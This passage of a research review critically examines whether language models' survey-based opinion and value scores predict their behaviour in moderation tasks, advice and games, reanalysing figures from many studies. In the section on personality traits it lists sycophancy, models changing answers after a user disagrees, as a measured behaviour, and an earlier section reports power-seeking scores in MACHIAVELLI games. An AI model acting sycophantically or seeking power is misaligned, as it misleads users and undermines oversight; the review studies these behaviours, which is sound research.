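| **Average as reported** | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Average without GLM-4-9B | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average with D3CODE correlated within each country | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
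| Average with both changes | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The first change removes GLM-4-9B, a model made in China that had an F1 of 0.38 on the Chinese comments, while every other model had at least 0.61. It also had a low DOVE score for China, so removing it lowers DOVE's correlation on COLD from 0.39 to 0.02 and eliminates DOVE's lead over WVS. GLM-4-9B had the best F1 of all twelve models on the American posts, so it could evidently do this kind of task. Its low F1 on the Chinese comments may have more to do with the prompt or the answer format than with values.

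The second change concerns D3CODE. For the other datasets, each correlation compares twelve models on one country's data, but for D3CODE the reported average pools 48 pairs of scores, one for each model and country. A pooled correlation can be high because countries differ, even if the scores don't distinguish between the models. All twelve models had their highest DOVE score with South Korea, and eleven had their best D3CODE result against South Korean labels. Within a single country, DOVE's correlation with F1 averages −0.01.

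The differences between countries may have little to do with alignment, because F1 depends on the share of comments, p, that a country's raters consider offensive. A model that flags every comment gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.28 when p is 16 per cent and 0.43 when p is 27 per cent. A difference in raters' strictness could therefore produce a gap as large as the one on D3CODE, where the twelve models' average F1 was 0.27 against Chinese labels and 0.43 against South Korean ones.

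DOVE's scores are also hard to compare between countries. By these scores, the models look closer to South Korean writers than to American ones, even though survey studies often find models closest to Americans. The American texts include personal blogs and Stack Exchange answers, whereas the Korean ones include petitions, so genre may explain some of the difference.

GlobalOpinionQA's average stays slightly below zero in every row. But with both changes, the WVS scores do better than DOVE, which weakens the claim that writing predicts detection much better than a survey does.

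### Twelve models are very few

With twelve models, a correlation must be at least 0.58 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of the correlations on the four national datasets is that strong. The closest is −0.56, between GlobalOpinionQA scores and results on KOLD, and it is in the opposite direction from the one expected.

Across twelve models, a single correlation of −0.13 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.65 to 0.48, and one of 0.32 has an interval of about −0.32 to 0.75. The data are therefore compatible with a GlobalOpinionQA score that predicts detection fairly well, and with a DOVE score that predicts it badly.

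These intervals are only a rough guide because the reported figures are averages of five correlations. Averaging usually reduces noise, but all five correlations use the same twelve models, so their errors are related and averaging reduces noise less than it would with five separate groups of models. The models aren't fully independent either, since two of the Japanese ones belong to the same family and developers often train on overlapping web text.

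To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, a researcher needs about 85 models. With twelve, the chance is about 15 per cent. Measurement noise increases the number of models needed. In the earlier example of the survey and the essays, it reduced the correlation from 0.6 to 0.38, and detecting a correlation of that size takes about 52 models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43, so testing dozens of models is feasible, but dozens from a few families would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

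The researchers measured the reliability of GlobalOpinionQA scores by splitting the questions, repeating the test and rewording the prompts. Reliability was about 0.99 or higher on all three checks, where 1 is perfect, so noise in these scores is probably not the main problem. The outcome measure may be noisier, because D3CODE's comments needed only one rating from each country to be included. Some "national" labels could therefore be one person's opinion.

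A more serious complication is that these tasks also test language ability. To detect offensive Korean comments, a model has to understand Korean slang, insults and allusions as well as share Korean standards. On three of the four national datasets, the best model came from that country: InternLM2 on the Chinese comments, CALM3 on the Japanese posts and EXAONE on the Korean comments. But EXAONE had the lowest DOVE score for South Korea of all twelve models. It may know Korean well without writing like a Korean author, in which case F1 mostly reflects skill with the language. Or it may share Korean standards and DOVE fails to detect this. Under either explanation, a DOVE score is not a good guide to which model to use for Korean moderation.

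The researchers were also testing their own method, and they chose the outcome, the rival methods and the way to average the results. With so few models, these choices can decide which method comes first. There is no sign that they tuned DOVE to the detection results, but someone else should repeat the comparison, preferably with more models and with the analysis fixed in advance.

They also removed parts of DOVE to see which ones mattered, and every reduced version predicted worse. The appendix gives identical scores for two of these versions, but the main text gives their correlations as 0.05 and 0.22, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

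### Is the GlobalOpinionQA score about countries at all?

GlobalOpinionQA also did badly in the same paper's other checks, so its poor result on this one task is less likely to be due to the task alone.

The researchers first used value priming, which means pushing a model towards a country's values. They told gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, to answer as a Chinese, Japanese, South Korean or American person. With a good measure, the model's score should then rise for that country and fall for dissimilar ones. On GlobalOpinionQA, the score for the target country fell by an average of 1.6 per cent. Even the score for the United States fell when the model answered as an American.

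DOVE's score for the target country rose by an average of 5.6 per cent. Nearly all of that rise came from the Chinese role, where the score rose by 20 per cent. It rose by about 2 per cent each for the Japanese and South Korean roles, and fell by 2 per cent for the American role.

This test is valid only if the model can answer as Chinese people would. If gpt-oss-120b is bad at guessing their survey answers, a falling score is accurate. Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country did move their model's answers towards that country's, sometimes too far, so the new result may apply only to one model and one prompt.

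The next check was convergent validity, the agreement between methods. GlobalOpinionQA's scores had an average correlation of −0.18 with those of the other methods. DOVE had the highest average, only 0.06, which the paper calls acceptable. The six methods hardly agree, so "aligned with Japan" can describe quite different models depending on the method. The low correlations don't show which methods are faulty, since a good method would also correlate poorly with five bad ones.

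The discriminant check tested whether scores for similar countries correlate more strongly than scores for dissimilar ones. The researchers treated the three Asian countries as similar and the United States as different. A model's score for Japan should then be a better predictor of its score for South Korea than of its score for the United States. On GlobalOpinionQA, the correlations between similar countries were 0.02 lower than those between dissimilar ones.

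This is because, as the appendix shows, the same six models take the top six places for all four countries, with similarity scores between 59 and 72 out of 100. The other six score between 43 and 54 for every country. Across the twelve models, the scores for Japan and the United States correlate at more than 0.99. In this experiment, GlobalOpinionQA effectively gave each model a single score with small variations by country, which can't predict whether a model will suit Japanese users better than American ones.

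The pattern in the appendix is likely caused by differences in how evenly the models spread probability across the answer options. Jensen–Shannon similarity gives a low score to a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option, whichever country it is compared with. The pattern would therefore appear if one group of models did this and another spread its probability more evenly. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how evenly the models spread their answers, but it would be easy to check.

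DOVE has a milder form of the same problem. Its scores for Japan and the United States correlate at 0.94, and its discriminant result is barely above zero. Models that write more like Japanese authors also write more like American ones, probably because some models write more like people in general.

### Whose judgements does a model share?

A benchmark that claims to show whose opinions a model reflects should predict whose judgements the model shares. F1 on Korean comments is a poor measure of shared judgement because it depends on the model's competence in Korean as well as its agreement with Koreans. A better test would compare the model's labels with those that people from different countries gave to the same posts.

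Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built a dataset that makes this possible. They had people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority decided the country's label.

Annotators' labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often, on 83.7 per cent, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0 per cent. Pairs of countries further apart on an index of cultural distance tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66 over ten pairs). The disagreements came mostly from different readings of sarcasm and annotators' biases on divisive topics.

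Lee and colleagues found that language models of the time were more accurate when scored against Australian, British and American labels than against labels from the other two countries. This resembles the Western lean that Durmus and colleagues had found with survey questions. Testing whether models with a stronger lean on the survey also had a wider accuracy gap would require both measurements for many models.

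Comparisons between the countries' labels are also confounded. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. The labels from Singapore tended to differ most from the rest, and some of that difference could come from the platform and its users. Labels also varied with race, gender and education. If one country's annotators were better educated than another's, a model might match their labels because of their education, and a researcher would mistake this for alignment with the country. A careful study would recruit the same way in every country and compare people with similar backgrounds.

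Even with clean labels, overall agreement is a poor measure because the two countries agree on most posts, and a capable model will do well on those with either set of labels. The informative posts are the ones on which the countries disagree. Suppose only Americans call one set of 200 posts hateful, and only Singaporeans call another set of 200 hateful. If a model flags 120 of the first set and 80 of the second, its lean towards American judgement is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, with a margin of error of about 0.1. A model that flags nearly everything, say 180 in each set, has a lean of zero, so strictness alone doesn't produce a lean. General ability mostly cancels out as well, although knowledge of local slang could still affect the result.

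Researchers could calculate this lean for many models and correlate it with the difference between each model's American and Singaporean alignment scores. Using differences for both measures would remove the general factor that dominates the GlobalOpinionQA scores.

The scores in the DOVE appendix allow a crude version of this, because D3CODE has labels from four countries for the same comments. Each model's F1 against American labels, minus its average F1 against the three sets of Asian labels, can be compared with the same difference in its alignment scores. Across the twelve models, the two differences correlate at 0.51 for GlobalOpinionQA, 0.19 for DOVE and −0.23 for WVS. GlobalOpinionQA, which is near the bottom of the table, has the highest correlation of the three here.

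The correlation of 0.51 is weak evidence that GlobalOpinionQA predicts downstream results. Its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.84, it drops to 0.30 without GLM-4-9B, and a difference in F1 still depends on how readily a model flags comments. But the change in sign makes it hard to treat the reported −0.13 as conclusive evidence against the benchmark. The choice of outcome affects the result at least as much as the choice of survey does.

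### Changing the lean while holding the task fixed

Differences in ability could always explain the results of comparing finished models, since the models differ in size, languages and training. Changing only the political lean of one model avoids much of this problem. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that fills in missing words.

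The researchers first measured the model's political lean with the Political Compass Test. They gave the model a statement followed by "I [blank] with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with those of "disagree", "refute" and similar words. This method is closer to OpinionQA's use of letter probabilities than to asking the model for an essay, though it measures political position instead of similarity to a population.

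Next, they trained copies of the model on further text from left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and Reddit communities. The copies generally shifted toward the political leaning of that text. On a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller.

Finally, Feng and colleagues trained the original model and its four partisan copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples and settings for all five. The hate speech data identified the group each post attacked, and the misinformation data identified the source of each claim.

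The five versions performed about the same overall, but their performance differed significantly between posts about different identity groups and between claims from different partisan sources. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this, because a detector can catch more abuse of one group and less of another without any change in its total.

The average F1 in the DOVE test could hide the same thing. A shift in values may change which offensive comments a model misses without changing how many it misses. A survey score would then not predict accuracy, but it might be quite useful for predicting whom the errors affect. That is arguably more valuable to a company that moderates posts, since it can already measure accuracy with ordinary testing.

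The experiment does not show that the lean caused the difference. Left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit communities differ in vocabulary, in the groups they discuss and in the insults they use or quote, so a copy could have learned more about abuse of a particular group without acquiring any general outlook. The training text would then explain both the compass score and the pattern of errors. The score might still predict errors in that case, but only for models whose lean came from similar text, and modern assistants acquire much of theirs from later training on human feedback. Five versions of one model are also too few to estimate how closely the compass score tracks the errors.

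### Using written text as the outcome

Offensive-comment detection is a convenient downstream task because a dataset supplies the right answers. The text a chat model writes is more relevant to most of its users, but researchers have to decide what that text should match.

Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, tested six models on tasks that people really give them. The models wrote stories on 35 topics and answered open-ended questions on 345 more, with each prompt naming one of 193 nationalities. This produced more than 370,000 stories and 3.6 million answers. Among other questions, they examined whether a model writes similar texts for two countries whose people hold similar values, as measured by surveys such as the WVS.

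The design partly avoids the problem of small samples, because 193 nationalities give thousands of pairs of countries to compare. But the predictor is people's survey answers, not the model's behavior. A strong relationship would suggest that a model's stories reflect real cultural differences, and a weak one that they reflect something else, such as the food and place names it associates with each country. Neither result would establish whether a model's own score on the WVS or GlobalOpinionQA predicts its stories.

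A researcher could test that by also asking each of the six models the same survey questions in the role of each nationality, then checking whether the countries a model treats as similar in the survey are also the ones for which it writes similar stories. This tests prediction within a model, so it doesn't need 85 models. The researcher would have to compare the stories by the values they express, because two stories about a wedding can have the same plot but express different views on whether the bride should obey her father.

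## Does changing a model's survey answers change its behaviour?

A researcher can test for a link between survey answers and behaviour by changing one model's answers and checking whether its behaviour changes too. This keeps other differences between models from affecting the result, as they can in a correlation across finished models. Feng and colleagues did something close to this with RoBERTa, but the partisan text they trained it on changed other things besides its survey answers. A more direct test is to train the model on the survey answers themselves.

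Training a model on survey answers could change its answers and its behaviour for different reasons. Suppose a model trained on Turkish answers to the World Values Survey gets better at detecting offensive Turkish posts. It may have adopted Turkish standards, but hundreds of single-number answers may also have taught it to reply briefly and clearly, which would help on any yes-or-no task. To separate these explanations, researchers can train a second copy on the same questions with the model's original answers, which gives it the same practice without new opinions. They can also train a copy on Korean answers and test it on the Turkish posts. If that copy does equally well, the improvement did not come from the Turkish opinions.

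Even if training a model to give different survey answers clearly changed its behaviour, that wouldn't show that survey scores predict the behaviour of ordinary models, which haven't had this training. Training can shift a model's answers by much more than ordinary models differ from one another, and ordinary models' scores also vary for reasons unrelated to opinion, such as how evenly they spread probability over the options. If the training didn't change behaviour, the scores might still be predictive for ordinary models. The training may have taught only a narrow habit of giving certain numbers, whereas an ordinary model's answers and essays could both reflect the same training text.

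### Changing the answers with a prompt

The easiest intervention is to give the model a role, but this doesn't always move its answers as intended. Khan and colleagues could not reliably steer models to a country's opinions, and in DOVE's value-priming test, gpt-oss-120b's answers on GlobalOpinionQA moved slightly away from those of the target country. Researchers therefore have to measure both the model's survey answers and its behaviour under each role.

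Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured both survey answers and behaviour in seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each model 162 personas, such as "lawyer", "gay person" and "Fidel Castro". Under each persona, the model answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, altruism and the perceived harm of hate speech, then rated how offensive and racist 626 tweets were. An earlier study had collected the same attitudes and ratings from 184 people.

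The researchers measured how the personas' attitudes correlated with their ratings and compared these correlations with those found in people. In six of the seven models, the correlations were closer to the human ones than they would have been with random attitudes. In most models, for example, personas that saw more harm in hate speech also gave higher ratings to tweets targeting Black people, as human annotators did.

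In the human data, people with more racist beliefs found tweets targeting Black people less offensive, but found tweets written in African-American English more offensive. Most models' personas treated the two kinds of tweet alike, and only the seven-billion-parameter version of Gemma reproduced the difference.

This is some evidence that a persona's questionnaire answers predict its judgements, but it doesn't show how well they predict them. The researchers compared the patterns using cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the correlations. If every correlation were 0.5 in people and 0.05 in a model, the similarity would be perfect even though the model's attitudes predicted almost nothing. Refusals also left gaps in the data. GPT-4 refused about 98 per cent of the attitude questions when playing the Austrian politician Jörg Haider and 23 per cent when playing Rosa Luxemburg.

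The prompt also included the persona for both the questionnaire and the tweet ratings. A model can base both sets of responses on what people expect of a fascist, without either set depending on the other. The results are therefore stronger evidence about consistent role-play than about how a model behaves with no assigned role.

### Training on the World Values Survey

Training changes the model itself, so the prompt doesn't have to assign it a role. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 50 WVS questions paired with the average answers of one of nine cultures. They defined the cultures by language, with Jordan and Iraq representing Arabic culture, for example. Because 50 examples is a small training set, they added about 500 more per culture by having GPT-4 reword the questions and swap in synonyms, keeping the answers fixed.

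The tests covered 59 datasets with 68,607 texts, mostly for yes-or-no tasks such as detecting hate speech, bias or spam. The culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average. A single model trained on all nine cultures beat it by only about half as much.

It is not obvious why these questions should help with such tasks. Sixteen of the 50 are about how often things happen, such as robberies in the neighbourhood or bribery of voters, so they measure local conditions more than values. When Li and colleagues trained on the 50 original questions alone, performance improved on some tasks and got worse on others. Most of the improvement came from adding the reworded versions, which contain no new opinions. These may have helped the model learn the opinions already in its training data, but they also gave it more training in answering questions.

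The trained models also hedged less. GPT-3.5 often discussed several perspectives or answered that it couldn't judge a comment without context, whereas the trained versions usually gave a clear verdict. Clear verdicts alone could raise the score on a yes-or-no test.

In a smaller test, Gemini Pro compared the models' replies to 65 open-ended questions on the survey's topics and preferred the trained model's replies in eight of the nine cultures. The Korean model had the largest lead, a net 40 of the 65 questions, although training had brought no clear improvement on the Korean classification tasks, which involved judging comments.

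In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with open models, but they were more sceptical from the start. Li and colleagues had cited a 1981 chapter on people's attitudes and behaviour as a reason to expect the two to be consistent, whereas Adilazuarda and colleagues cited it as evidence of a gap between the two. The newer study used the same 59 datasets and trained a separate adapter (a small set of additional weights) for each of ten cultures.

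Training on WVS data raised the average F1 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.8 to 27.2. The instruction-tuned version's score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. However, its score after training averaged 29.6 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the safest reading is that survey training made no difference to the instruction-tuned model.

The training did make both versions follow instructions better. The share of invalid replies, such as nonsense or answers that ignored the question, fell from 20.1 to 14.7 per cent in the base model and from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent in the instruction-tuned one. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell to zero. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that better instruction-following explains the base model's gain. The instruction-tuned model gave about half as many invalid replies but did not score higher, which suggests that its valid judgements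 did not improve and may have got worse.

They also tested every culture's adapter on every other culture's data. The results showed no pattern of adapters doing best on their own culture. If Korean survey answers had taught the model Korean standards, for example, the Korean adapter should have done best on Korean comments. The researchers summarise this in a distinctiveness score, which divides each adapter's result on its own culture by the best result any adapter achieved there, then averages over cultures. The score is 1 if every adapter does best on its own culture, but ten identical adapters would also score 1. The instruction-tuned Llama model scored 0.76. Qwen scored 0.92, which could mean that its adapters were well specialised or that they hardly differed.

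Survey training also changed results on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The average fell from 35.1 to 33.6 for the base Llama model and from 45.4 to 42.8 for the instruction-tuned one, although the paper's text calls the second change an improvement. Results for individual adapters varied far more, with the base model scoring 19.7 after training on Turkish answers and 48.7 after training on Bangladeshi ones. Bangladeshi opinions on work and immigration don't cover subjects that MMLU tests, such as chemistry, so the rise presumably came from a change in how the model answered questions. A rise in offensiveness detection could have the same cause.

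### Adding stories, facts and task examples

Adilazuarda and colleagues then supplemented the survey data with Wikipedia articles about each culture or with examples from NormAd, which describe everyday situations and the social norms that apply. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, adding NormAd to the survey data raised F1 on offensiveness from 29.6 to 40.9 and distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89. NormAd alone gave an F1 of 38.4, so most of the F1 gain didn't depend on the survey data. The MMLU score, however, fell to 19.6 with NormAd alone and rose to 50.4 with both.

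The other two models benefited much less. Adding NormAd raised Gemma's F1 from 39.2 to 40.0 but lowered Qwen's from 48.1 to 47.7, and distinctiveness rose by 0.02 in each. Adding Wikipedia instead slightly lowered both measures in these two models. Adding both sources lowered them further in Qwen and cut Gemma's distinctiveness to 0.73. The paper's claim that narratives consistently make models more distinctive therefore holds for NormAd combined with the survey, but not for Wikipedia.

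Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* that survey data are a poor match for these tasks. Knowing how important family is to people in a country, for instance, gives a model little help with subtle insults. Their alternative, CultureManager, has GPT-4o search the web for cultural material relevant to a task and turn it into labelled examples in the task's format.

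They compared the methods on ten of the test sets from *CultureLLM*, using the same instruction-tuned Llama model as Adilazuarda and colleagues. The table shows each culture's F1 score, averaged over two tasks.

| Culture and tasks | Untouched model | Cultural prompt | 50 WVS questions | Reworded WVS questions added | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (hate speech, offensive language) | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
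| Bengali (racism, threats) | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese (gender bias, spam) | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| Spanish (negative stance, stereotypes) | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Turkish (abuse, spam) | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Average | 40.3 | 48.7 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 54.9 |

CultureManager did best overall, but its training examples resembled the test, so its lead could have come from better cultural content, practice at the task, or both. The survey-trained models also did better than we would expect from the argument about a mismatch. For each kind of survey training in the table, the trained models beat the original model in four of the five cultures.

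Some of those gains are hard to attribute to values. Training on the reworded Turkish survey questions raised F1 on Turkish spam detection from 37.8 to 51.2, though opinions about religion or working mothers seem unlikely to help a model recognise spam. Similar training with German answers raised Qwen's F1 from 30.3 to 59.2 on CulturalBench, which tests cultural facts, such as food preferences and etiquette, that the WVS doesn't contain. A change in how readily the model answers "true" or "yes" would explain both results more easily than a change in values.

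Zhang and colleagues may have found gains where Adilazuarda and colleagues found none in the same model because the two studies used different baselines. Adilazuarda and colleagues gave their untrained model a prompt telling it to act as a chatbot that understood the country's culture. Zhang and colleagues' untrained model, shown in the table, apparently had only an instruction to answer 1 or 0. A cultural prompt alone raised that model's average by about eight points, roughly as much as training on one culture's reworded survey questions did. Training on the reworded questions of all five cultures together, which the table leaves out, raised it by about ten. If training and prompting help in much the same way, survey training will look useful only when the comparison model has no cultural prompt. The studies also used different selections of test sets, and Adilazuarda and colleagues let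 the models reply freely.

This doesn't explain the gains in *CultureLLM*, where GPT-3.5 seems to have had a cultural prompt too. GPT-3.5's tendency to hedge is a more likely cause.

A more basic problem is that none of the main results in these three papers show how much training changed the models' answers to new survey questions. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether a model that fails the downstream task learned the opinions but didn't apply them there, or never learned them.

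### A test with a matched control

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and conformity. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters rated each statement from 1 to 6. To lower one value, the researchers trained a copy of the model to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its original ratings for all the others. They also trained a control copy on the same prompts with every rating unchanged.

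The survey answers changed as intended. Ratings of new statements about the chosen value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Ratings for the other values changed by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

For the behavioural test, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, a poster who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who cares a lot about security should side with the poster, and someone who doesn't should side with the friend. GPT-4o assigned each post a value and the two expected verdicts. Two people checked 290 of these assignments and rated them 4.1 out of 5 for the choice of value and 4.4 for the verdicts.

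The models chose between "in the wrong", "not in the wrong" and a neutral verdict. Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities from the trained copy with those from the control:

gain = change in P(low-value verdict) − change in P(high-value verdict) + 0.5 × change in P(remaining verdict)

If lowering security moves ten percentage points of probability from siding with the poster to siding with the friend, the gain is 20. The table gives the results for the seven values with enough posts.

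| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by number of posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

The verdicts moved in the expected direction in 17 of the 21 cases. This is much better evidence of a link than a rise in F1, because the control had the same practice with the format. However, the change in survey answers poorly predicted the size of the effect. Ratings fell by similar amounts in all three models, but the average gain was more than three times as large in Qwen as in Falcon. Security alone accounted for over half of Qwen's average gain.

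Conformity-related behaviour moved in the wrong direction in every model, even though conformity's survey ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements was the cause. About three quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while statements about most other values more often described actions. When they rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the gain became positive in all three models, ranging from 2.0 to 3.6. When they rewrote the universalism statements in terms of restraint, Qwen's gain fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

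The rewritten statements were meant to express the same value, and the target rating was still 1, but the effect on behaviour could disappear or reverse. A researcher who sees only a model's low rating for a value therefore wouldn't know which effect to expect. The training method also mattered. Preference tuning with the same statements, which rewarded the model for choosing text opposed to the value, produced average gains of only −3.6 to 1.1.

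The researchers also trained models to rate values higher, using ratings of 6. This changed their verdicts much less, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly.

A smaller test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record an agent's points, power-seeking and ethical violations. Lowering achievement reduced all three models' game scores, by 3.1 to 9.6. Lowering power had no consistent effect on power-seeking, which rose by 5.5 in Llama, fell by 1.7 in Falcon and stayed the same in Qwen. Nie and colleagues point out that their power statements were mostly about legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, whereas the games measure something closer to domination. A survey and a test of behaviour can therefore use the same label for different things.

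The experiment is a limited test of opinion-alignment benchmarks because it changed ratings of broad values instead of matching a population's opinion distribution. The Reddit test also offered three fixed verdicts, so it doesn't show what advice the models would write. It would help to know whether the copy with lowered security ratings shifts only on posts about security. If it became harsher towards posters in general, some of that shift could be mistaken for a change in values.

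### Training on beliefs and choices together

Researchers can also train a model on people's behaviour along with their stated views. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, did this with GPT-4.1 and data from 929 American adults who had played a robbery game. In the game, two beaches hold treasure, and a queen announces, perhaps falsely, where she has placed new security. Each player estimates how likely the security is to be at the first beach, the second or both, then robs one beach or neither.

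Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it had rated most likely to be protected, while people did so 24.7 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on about 30 people's responses cut the model's rate by more than half, and training on a quarter of the responses from all eight versions of the game brought it to about 24 per cent.

Agreement between stated beliefs and actions therefore improved, but only to the human level. The fine-tuned models also failed to reproduce some of the finer relations between them. The original analysis had 22 regression coefficients, which measured how beliefs and other factors related to choices, and 13 were statistically significant. The best fine-tuned model recovered ten of these with the right sign and produced three false positives.

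The training data contained both beliefs and choices, so the model could learn each from the human examples. The study shows that training can fix the mismatch between the two, at least in one game with one model. It doesn't show that changing a model's stated beliefs about the beaches changes which one it robs. To test that, a researcher would have to train a copy of the model on the belief answers alone.

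## Do survey answers foretell advice, choices and actions?

Someone choosing an ordinary chatbot, which researchers have not retrained on survey answers, might want to know whether its opinion scores indicate what it will advise or do. No published study appears to have used OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA scores to predict advice or the actions of agents.

For their opinion benchmark in *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions on 20 topics. They suggest that a model's stance on abortion could influence which doctors or organisations it recommends. But they acknowledge that they also haven't tested this link between opinions and advice, and they plan a new benchmark to check it.

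Kour and colleagues' results also suggest that on some topics a model has no single stance to carry over into its advice. The models answered consistently about women's rights and the environment, but took strong positions on opposite sides in different questions about free speech. Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent, with an average standard deviation of 0.64 within a topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prediction of its advice would depend heavily on which question the researcher asked. When models were asked directly which side they favoured, their replies were often less progressive than their detailed answers.

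The nearest evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and values, which several researchers have compared with models' advice and decisions.

### Self-ratings and advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned 155 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into statements about advice. For example, an item about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a claim that the model recommends doing so. They then produced matching scenarios for each statement, 2,262 in total. Each scenario is a short request for advice with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario.

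The researchers then compared how strongly 25 models agreed with the statements, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the advice the models gave. Each model answered every request 20 times in its own words, in no more than two sentences, and had to recommend one of the actions. Another model labelled the action each reply recommended, and its labels were right for all 100 replies the researchers checked. The comparison used only scenarios on which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, because a model might reasonably drop a general principle when one action is clearly better.

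The models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice than others. Every model's average self-rating for impulsiveness was also below 4, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence of a mismatch between self-ratings and advice, because a cautious person could also choose the impulsive action in half of a set of finely balanced dilemmas, and the study doesn't report self-ratings from its human raters.

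The researchers also tested whether, within each model, advice followed the statements the model agreed with most. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement went with less supportive advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret this as a lack of prediction, not as a stable reversal that a researcher could correct for. The scenarios may have contributed to these results. If nearly everyone accepts a principle, such as thinking before acting, a dilemma that divides people has to include strong reasons to break it. But this can't explain why the self-ratings were also a poor guide to how the models ranked against each other, since all 25 gave advice on the same scenarios.

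### Personality traits and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used behaviour that looks much less like the questionnaire. Twelve instruction-tuned models, from a small Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o, answered questionnaires on self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then did tasks that gave five measures of behaviour:

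- risk-taking, from how many of 32 cards a model turns over when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them
- stereotyping, from whether it pairs the names of one social group with more favourable words
- calibration, from how well its confidence in factual answers matches their accuracy
- self-consistency, from whether its confidence stays the same when it reviews an answer
- sycophancy, from whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees

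For most pairs of trait and task, research on people suggested which direction the association should go. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks, and people with more self-regulation tend to stereotype less. In the models, only about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the human direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

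At the usual threshold, about 5 per cent of associations would be significant by chance, so the 24 per cent observed suggests that the traits are related to some behaviour. A relationship in the "wrong" direction would still be useful for prediction if it held across models and tasks, but Han and colleagues found that the patterns varied with the trait, the task and the family of models.

Within individual models, associations went in the human direction 82 per cent of the time for Qwen3 235B, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance. Each figure comes from repeated runs of one model with different system prompts, random seeds and sampling settings. They test whether the model takes slightly more risks in runs where it scores slightly higher on extraversion. Much of the variation between such runs is probably noise,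 so a figure near 50 per cent doesn't rule out a link between lasting differences among models and their behaviour.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits with prompts. Telling the models to be agreeable sharply raised self-rated agreeableness under all three prompting methods, but it didn't consistently change sycophancy. A self-regulated persona raised self-rated self-regulation without significantly changing risk-taking. In the earlier study of 162 personas, attitudes and ratings of tweets did tend to move together. The tweet ratings were closely related to the questionnaire, whereas a card game has little obvious connection with a statement about self-control.

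### Values and everyday decisions

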